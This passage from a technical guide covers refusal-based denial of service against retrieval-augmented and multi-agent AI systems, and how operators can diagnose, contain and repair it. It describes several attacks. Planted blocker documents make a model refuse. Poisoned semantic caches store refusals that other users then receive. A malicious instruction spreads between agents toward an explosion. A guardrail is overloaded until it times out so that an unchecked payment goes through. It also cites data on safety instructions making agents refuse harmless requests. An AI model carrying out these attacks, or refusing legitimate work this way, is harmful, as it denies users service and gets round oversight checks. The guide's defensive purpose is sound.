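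Other detectors look for an agent that differs from the rest of its team. XG-Guard, described in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), turns the agents' messages into vectors, takes their average as the theme of the discussion, and flags agents far from that average. This method suits cases where a single saboteur changes the subject. But if four of five agents are repeating a contagious message such as CORBA, the average lies close to that message, and the detector could flag the one agent still working.

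### Telling an attack from an ordinary change

A sudden rise in refusals often has an innocent cause. The company may have updated its model, tightened a filter or deleted a document. The operator can separate these causes by replaying the failed questions and changing one part of the system at a time:

| Cause | Questions affected | Change that brings the answer back |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Many topics, from the day of the update | Previous model, same documents and filter |
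| Stricter filter | Topics close to what the filter forbids | Previous filter, same model and documents |
| Missing document | Questions that relied on it | Restoring the document |
| Planted document | One question or topic | Removing a document |

The replays require dated copies of the knowledge base and filter settings, and continued access to the old model, which a company that rents its model may not have. They should run in a test environment, because switching off a live filter would also let harmful requests through.

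More than one change may restore the answer. A blocker document could sit in a knowledge base for months without affecting the old model, then start working when the model is updated. Either going back to the old model or removing the document would then fix the problem. An operator who tested only the old model would blame the update and leave the document in place.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for RAGForensics: delete the texts it flags, ask the question again, and conclude that there was no attack if the response stays the same. This rule is unsafe for refusals because RAGForensics misses most jamming texts. In tests on Natural Questions, the rule would have misclassified 68% of successful jamming attacks as ordinary errors.

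An operator can also mistake a legitimate document for an attack. A real court order or safety recall can make a system decline a question, and removing it would bring the answer back just as removing a blocker would. The replay shows which document caused the refusal, but the operator still has to find out who added it and whether its claims are true.

Causes are harder to tell apart in teams of agents. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes a monitor with a second stage that classifies each alarm. This stage reduced the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average, but it mistook some deliberate manipulation for ordinary hallucination, in which a model makes things up.

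## Containing the failure and restoring service

An operator can often contain a failure before knowing whether an attacker caused it. The right measure depends on whether the fault is in a document, a conversation, an alarm or the messages between agents. Most of these measures also stop some legitimate work.

### Answering from each document separately

A blocker document works because the model reads it alongside the good documents. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keep them apart. The main version of their defence, RobustRAG, has five steps:

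1. Ask the model the question once for each retrieved document, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if that document doesn't help.
2. Discard the "I don't know" replies and count the *n* that remain.
3. Extract the keywords from each remaining reply, and count how many replies contain each one.
4. Keep the keywords that appear in at least min(α*n*, β) replies, where α and β are settings.
5. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords, without any documents, and ask for the final answer.

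Suppose a customer asks when a bank branch opens on Saturdays, and one of the five retrieved documents is a blocker. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the researchers' settings for long answers, the result might be:

| Document | Reply from this document alone | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Branch page | "It opens at 9:00" | Counted |
| Parking notice | "I don't know" | Discarded |
| Newsletter | "9:00 on Saturdays" | Counted |
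| Blocker | "I don't know" | Discarded |
| Leaflet | "The branch opens at 9:00" | Counted |

Three replies remain, so a keyword has to appear in at least two of them (the threshold is 1.2). "9:00" appears in all three. If the blocker instead produced a refusal that cited a security risk, four replies would remain and the threshold would rise to 1.6. "Security risk" would then be dropped because it would appear only once.

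Xiang and colleagues point out that useful documents normally have to outnumber malicious ones. A blocker that produces only "I don't know" is easier to defeat, because that reply isn't counted and one good document may be enough. An attacker can avoid this by provoking a refusal with different wording. If only the leaflet gave the opening time, two replies would be counted, the threshold would be 0.8, and both "9:00" and "security risk" would reach the final prompt. The blocker also takes up one of the five places, so it may push out the only document with the answer.

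The researchers tested attacks that plant false answers, not blockers, but their guarantees cover both. For each question, they work out every final answer an attacker could cause by writing anything at all in one of ten documents. They count the question as guaranteed only if all those answers are correct. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were:

| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
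|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News questions, short answer | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence barely reduces the accuracy of short answers, but it harms long ones more because keywords preserve so little of a text. It also made responses 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. A system using it can't easily answer questions that combine facts from several documents, since no single document holds the answer. Xiang and colleagues leave these questions to future work.

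RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds when half the documents are malicious. This may explain why planted instructions often defeated it in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where planted texts could fill the whole context.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, try to recover the lost accuracy. Their system also answers from each document separately, but then uses a smaller model to test every pair of answers for contradictions. It finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another and gives the model those documents in full. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. With GPT-4o-mini and an injected instruction in the top-ranked of ten documents, the scores were:

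| Defence | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 | 77.9 |

These attacks also aimed for a particular false output, and Shen and colleagues rely on that output contradicting the truth. A refusal may not contradict anything. For example, a claim that a court has sealed some records is compatible with any opening time, so the blocker could stay in the chosen set and reach the model alongside the good documents. The system first discards "I don't know" replies, a minor step that the researchers added to deal with irrelevant documents, and its defense against blockers would depend mostly on that step.

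*PRA-RAG* (2026) compares groups of documents instead of single ones. It forms every possible group of *n* documents from the *K* retrieved and looks for a text close to what most groups have in common. One planted document appears in a fraction *n*/*K* of the groups, so the method requires 2*n* < *K* to keep most groups clean. With five documents in groups of two, one planted document leaves six of the ten groups clean, but two leave only three.

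### Removing text from a conversation

Text that triggers a refusal, like Anthropic's test string, keeps doing so until somebody removes it from the conversation history. The sample code in Anthropic's documentation clears the whole history after a refusal. That is the safest choice for a short chat, but an agent could lose hours of stored work.

If the operator can find the turn that causes the refusals, they can remove it and keep the rest of the conversation. They can search by replaying half of the history at a time. If the first half alone causes a refusal, the triggering text is there, and otherwise it is in the second half. Repeating this on the half that contains the text takes six replays for 64 turns, provided that a single turn causes the refusal by itself. The operator should also check any summary that the software has made of earlier turns, because it may contain the same text.

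Isolation keeps text that triggers refusals out of the main conversation. A separate model with no tools and an empty history opens each web page and fills in a short form, for example with a price and a delivery date. The main agent receives only the form. If the page makes the reading model refuse, the software discards that model's context, marks the page as unreadable and moves on.

The form works best with numbers, dates and fixed choices, since a free-text field could pass the attack on to the main agent. However, the agent will miss anything the form has no field for. If the unreadable page is the only source of a necessary fact, the task still fails, but the agent can continue with other tasks.

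Clearing a conversation doesn't undo an agent's earlier actions. An agent that sent an email before the reset may send it again afterwards. The software therefore needs to keep a record of completed actions outside the conversation, and the agent has to check it before taking a step.

### Checking alarms outside the model

A language model can't tell from a transcript who raised an alarm. Ordinary software can check alarms from machines before the model sees them. A smoke detector and the robot's controller can share a secret key, and the detector attaches to each alarm a tag that it calculates as

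tag = MAC(key, device, counter, message)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose result, called a tag, nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects the alarm if the tags differ. A loudspeaker that plays the word "smoke" produces no valid tag. A recording of an old alarm also fails, because the counter rises with each alarm.

Authenticating warnings doesn't help with people, since a visitor who sees a child in the robot's path has no key. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, telling the model to distrust all speech made it ignore nearly all genuine spoken warnings. A robot could instead respond to unauthenticated speech with a short pause while other sensors check for danger. If each pause lasts three seconds and an attacker plays a warning every ten, the robot loses 30% of its time instead of all of it.

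The sensors have to be independent of each other and of the microphone. Suppose a robot has three, each of which misses 5% of real hazards, and it stops when at least two detect one. If their errors are independent, it misses

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of hazards. An attacker who fakes a reading on one sensor can't stop the robot without a second reading. But an attacker who silences one raises the share of missed hazards to about 10%, because both remaining sensors then have to detect the danger. A hardware circuit that cuts power on contact doesn't depend on the model at all, so neither a false sentence nor an instruction to ignore audio can change it.

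### Limiting and restarting a network of agents

A contagious message spreads until it runs out of agents or something stops it. A hop limit caps how many times agents can pass a message on. Suppose 40 agents form a tree in which one coordinator directs three managers, each manager directs three supervisors, and each supervisor directs three workers. Messages can travel both up and down. A two-hop limit gives:

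| Entry point | Agents reached, including the first |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 |
| Manager | 1 + 4 + 11 = 16 |
| Supervisor | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 |
| Worker | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |

Without the limit, the message could reach all 40 agents. A message that enters through a manager reaches more agents than one that enters through the coordinator, because it can spread both up and down.

The software has to keep the count itself, and each reply has to inherit the count of the message that prompted it. An agent that copies a message writes a new one, so a counter that restarts with each new message would never reach the limit. The limit also applies to legitimate work. The coordinator's instructions need three hops to reach the 27 workers, so the software would have to deliver approved task orders by a separate route.

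A message quota slows the spread but doesn't stop it. If every agent can send only one message per turn, the number of affected agents can at most double each turn. A message entering at the coordinator then needs at least six turns to reach everyone, compared with three without a quota. The extra turns give a monitor time to react, but an agent that uses its quota on copies has none left for useful messages. Capping a run's length also limits the waste. Anthropic lets developers cap an agent's turns, and the software reports when a run reaches the limit.

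Quarantine blocks messages to and from a suspicious agent while the others continue. Isolating a worker removes only that agent from the tree, but isolating a manager also cuts off the 12 agents below it. An attacker who can make a healthy manager look suspicious could trigger a quarantine that disables a third of the network.

If the message has already spread, the operator has to restart the affected agents together, or they will reinfect one another:

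1. Cut the links between the agents and stop them.
2. Delete the messages waiting in their queues.
3. Restore each agent from a state saved before the message arrived.
4. Remove or block the original source.
5. Restore the links and give the agents their unfinished tasks.

If the software saves its state every ten minutes and the message arrived 25 minutes ago, the newest safe copy may be almost 35 minutes old. Saving more often reduces the lost work, but the operator still has to keep copies old enough to predate an attack that went unnoticed for days.

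### A defence that made agents less cooperative

Agents can also protect themselves by distrusting one another's messages. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this defense in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, presented at the AI conference AAAI. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents and sent one a malicious instruction to make the laboratory robot cause an explosion. The instruction usually had to pass through other agents before reaching the robot.

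They tried two kinds of defence, each in two versions. Safety instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to work against the spread. Memory "vaccines" gave each agent a false memory of receiving a different malicious request and refusing it. In the active version, the agent also remembered warning its colleagues. To measure cooperation, the researchers then gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how many they followed. The averages over five OpenAI models from 2024 were:

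| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless unusual instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented about one explosion per nine runs, but agents given the passive version followed 40% fewer unusual requests. On one version of GPT-4o, the active version reduced the share of unusual requests that agents followed from 91.7% to 16.7%. An operator who adopted these instructions to keep a team of agents available could therefore cause much of the damage that an attacker wanted.

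The vaccines avoided this loss. This suggests that a model learns a narrower lesson from an example of refusing an attack than from a general warning. The vaccines' advantage in preventing explosions is less certain, because the gap between the active vaccine and the active instructions is about the size of the sampling error.

The safety figures also don't show whether the agents could still do their work. A run counted as safe if no explosion occurred, even if it ended because all the agents had stopped exchanging messages, so a team paralysed by a defence would have received the top safety score. Peigné and colleagues recommend measuring whether the whole system still completes its work, which their test of unusual instructions does only indirectly.

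### Falling back to something else

When containment fails, a service can still help the user get an answer by sending the question to a second model, showing plain search results or passing the case to a person.

A second model helps only if the same text doesn't stop it too. If two models each refuse 20% of the attacked questions, both refuse only 4% when their refusals are independent, but near 20% when the same sentence triggers both. The blocker documents that Shafran and colleagues optimised for one model rarely worked on another, so a second model should help against those. It should help much less against TabooRAG, whose invented legal and safety risks work across models. Sending the question without the retrieved documents avoids the blocker, but the model may then lack the facts it needs to answer.

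If the model refuses to answer, the system can still show plain search results. The blocker document may appear in the list, but the user can skip it and read the others. This works poorly if planted texts fill the list, and it doesn't help an agent that was supposed to book a flight. A person can usually recognise an absurd refusal and finish the task, but an attacker who triggers a thousand refusals a day can overwhelm a small support team.

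Anthropic's developer documentation *Refusals and fallback* describes a setup that automatically sends the same request to another Claude model after a classifier stops a response. Developers can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose one based on the kind of refusal. If every model declines, the user gets the last refusal.

Several details limit this protection:

- Only a classifier's decision triggers the retry. If the model itself declines, for example because a blocker document convinced it, the reply is ordinary text and no fallback starts.
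- If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the user gets the original refusal. An attacker who causes enough refusals could therefore exhaust the fallback.
- The setting doesn't carry over to model calls that an agent makes through its tools, so each helper agent needs its own.
- Some refusals have no recommended fallback, including those for requests to reveal a model's internal reasoning.

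Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alarm on the gap between the two counts. The gap is the number of refused requests that never got an answer.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* described another exception. If a classifier stopped the response after the model had used Anthropic's own web search, the system returned the refusal without trying a fallback. A planted web page would create this situation. The current version doesn't mention the exception, so Anthropic may have removed the exception itself.

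A fallback can also hide the failure. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the coding tool Claude Code sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model answered. An operator who counts only missing answers would not notice an attacker keeping users on a weaker model.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* (May 2026) describes sending risky traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes holding a response for a further check, then either continuing or withholding it. During such a delay, OpenAI has also offered users a retry on a faster model that may be less capable.

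### Failing closed or failing open

A system fails closed if it stops when a safety check raises an alarm or gives no verdict, and fails open if it carries on. An attacker can exploit either behavior.

The argument for failing closed is that some harm can't be undone. A user can repeat a refused request later, but nobody can recall a stolen payment or published instructions for a weapon. An attacker who knows that a system fails open can also overload the check to bypass it. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a shopping agent submitted an unchecked payment when its guardrail timed out. On this view, operators should accept some false refusals to prevent attackers from bypassing the check by making it time out, and should reduce those refusals by making the check more accurate.

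The argument for failing open is that if a system always stops, anyone who can write to it can shut it down. Stopping can also cause harm, for example when a security team's agent refuses to analyse an ongoing intrusion. If false refusals are frequent, staff are more likely to switch the check off or use a tool without one.

Automatic penalties can spread the damage beyond one request. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to some models after suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a company doesn't send a separate identifier for each user, the whole company may lose access. An attacker who got enough suspicious text into one employee's requests might in principle cut off everyone at the company, though there is no public record of such an attack.

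Neither position has to govern a whole system. For each action, an operator can compare the worst an attacker could achieve under each rule:

| Action | Attacker's gain if the check fails closed | Attacker's gain if it fails open | Safer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a public page | No summary | An unchecked summary | Open |
| Edit a draft | Delay | A bad edit that somebody can reverse | Usually open |
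| Pay a new supplier | A late payment | Stolen money | Closed |
| Move a robot arm near a person | A halted arm | An injury | Closed |

This comparison is misleading when a low-risk step leads to a dangerous one. An unchecked summary may supply the account number for a payment, so the later check has to examine the payment itself and not rely on earlier steps being safe.

Sending a flagged request to a less capable model is a compromise, because the user may still get an answer and the model is less able to help with anything dangerous. Anthropic sets how flagged requests are handled separately for each model and type of risk, so a request may go to a weaker model in one category and be refused in another. But the weaker model may be easier to attack in other ways. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, jamming worked far more often on a small Llama 3 model than on GPT-5.2.

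### When a bad answer outlives its source

Deleting a blocker document may not restore the answer, because the service may have stored the refusal. Many services keep earlier questions and answers in a semantic cache. When a new question arrives, the cache turns it into a vector and looks for an earlier question with a similar meaning. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.8 by default in the open-source program GPTCache), the service returns the old answer without calling the language model.

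*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, which Wu, Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, showed that an ordinary user can exploit this sharing. The attacker sends a question whose vector resembles that of a popular question, but words it so that the model gives the reply the attacker wants. The cache stores this question and its reply. The attacker then asks the popular question to check that the planted reply comes back, and other users who ask it get the same reply. One use the paper lists is denial of service, in which a request for help planning a trip gets a polite refusal.

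The attack succeeded 88% of the time on GPTCache with text answers, and 82%, 89% and 87% of the time on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Alibaba's caching services. These rates cover planted replies in general, so they don't show how often a planted refusal would work. Existing defences detected the attack poorly. The researchers' own detector scored 0.87 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

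A cached refusal is an unusually clear example of semantic denial of service. The user gets nothing useful, and the computing ratio *c* falls well below 1 because the service doesn't run the language model.

The same mechanism can preserve a refusal that began with a planted document:

1. A user asks a question, and the blocker document causes a refusal.
2. The cache stores the question and the refusal.
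3. The operator finds the document and deletes it.
4. Another user asks a similar question and gets the stored refusal, without any search of the cleaned knowledge base.

How long a cached refusal lasts depends on how the cache discards entries. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default. If it removes the oldest first and the service adds 200 a day, the refusal stays for five days. If it removes the least recently used entry, every repetition of the question renews the refusal, so the refusal of a popular question may never clear by itself. Alibaba's default expiry time of ten seconds would clear the refusal almost immediately. An attacker can plant an entry again after it expires, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that heavy traffic may remove it sooner.

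The operator also has to bypass the cache while looking for the cause. Otherwise, in leave-one-out testing, the cached refusal would come back whichever document the operator removed, and no document would appear to be the cause.

### Cleaning up and verifying the repair

The order of the clean-up matters, because a source that is still active can refill whatever the operator has emptied. If the operator clears the cache first, the next question brings back the blocker's refusal and stores it again. A workable order is:

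1. Close the route by which the text arrived, such as a stolen account or an open upload form.
2. Remove the planted documents, including duplicates and the copies in the search index. Keep an isolated copy as evidence.
3. Delete affected memories, conversation histories and summaries.
4. Clear stored answers from every cache, including any kept by an outside provider.
5. Repeat the failed questions, first without the cache and then with it.

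Steps 2 and 3 depend on the operator being able to identify everything the attack affected. This is much easier with a record that links each saved memory and cached answer to the documents it came from. Without one, the operator may have to delete everything created since the attack began, including useful material. A backdoor in a model's parameters would survive all five steps, so the operator would need to replace the model with a clean one.

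After a fallback, Anthropic can keep sending the same conversation to the fallback model for about an hour. An operator who tests a repaired system in an old conversation may therefore test the wrong model, so operators should run each test in a new conversation and record which model answered.

A few successful replies don't prove the service has recovered. If the repaired system still failed 14% of the time, it would pass all of 20 independent tests about once in 20 attempts. Passing 300 tests without a failure gives similar confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As with routine test questions, some tests should use new wordings and others should be requests the system ought to refuse, in case somebody loosened a filter during the attack and forgot to restore it.
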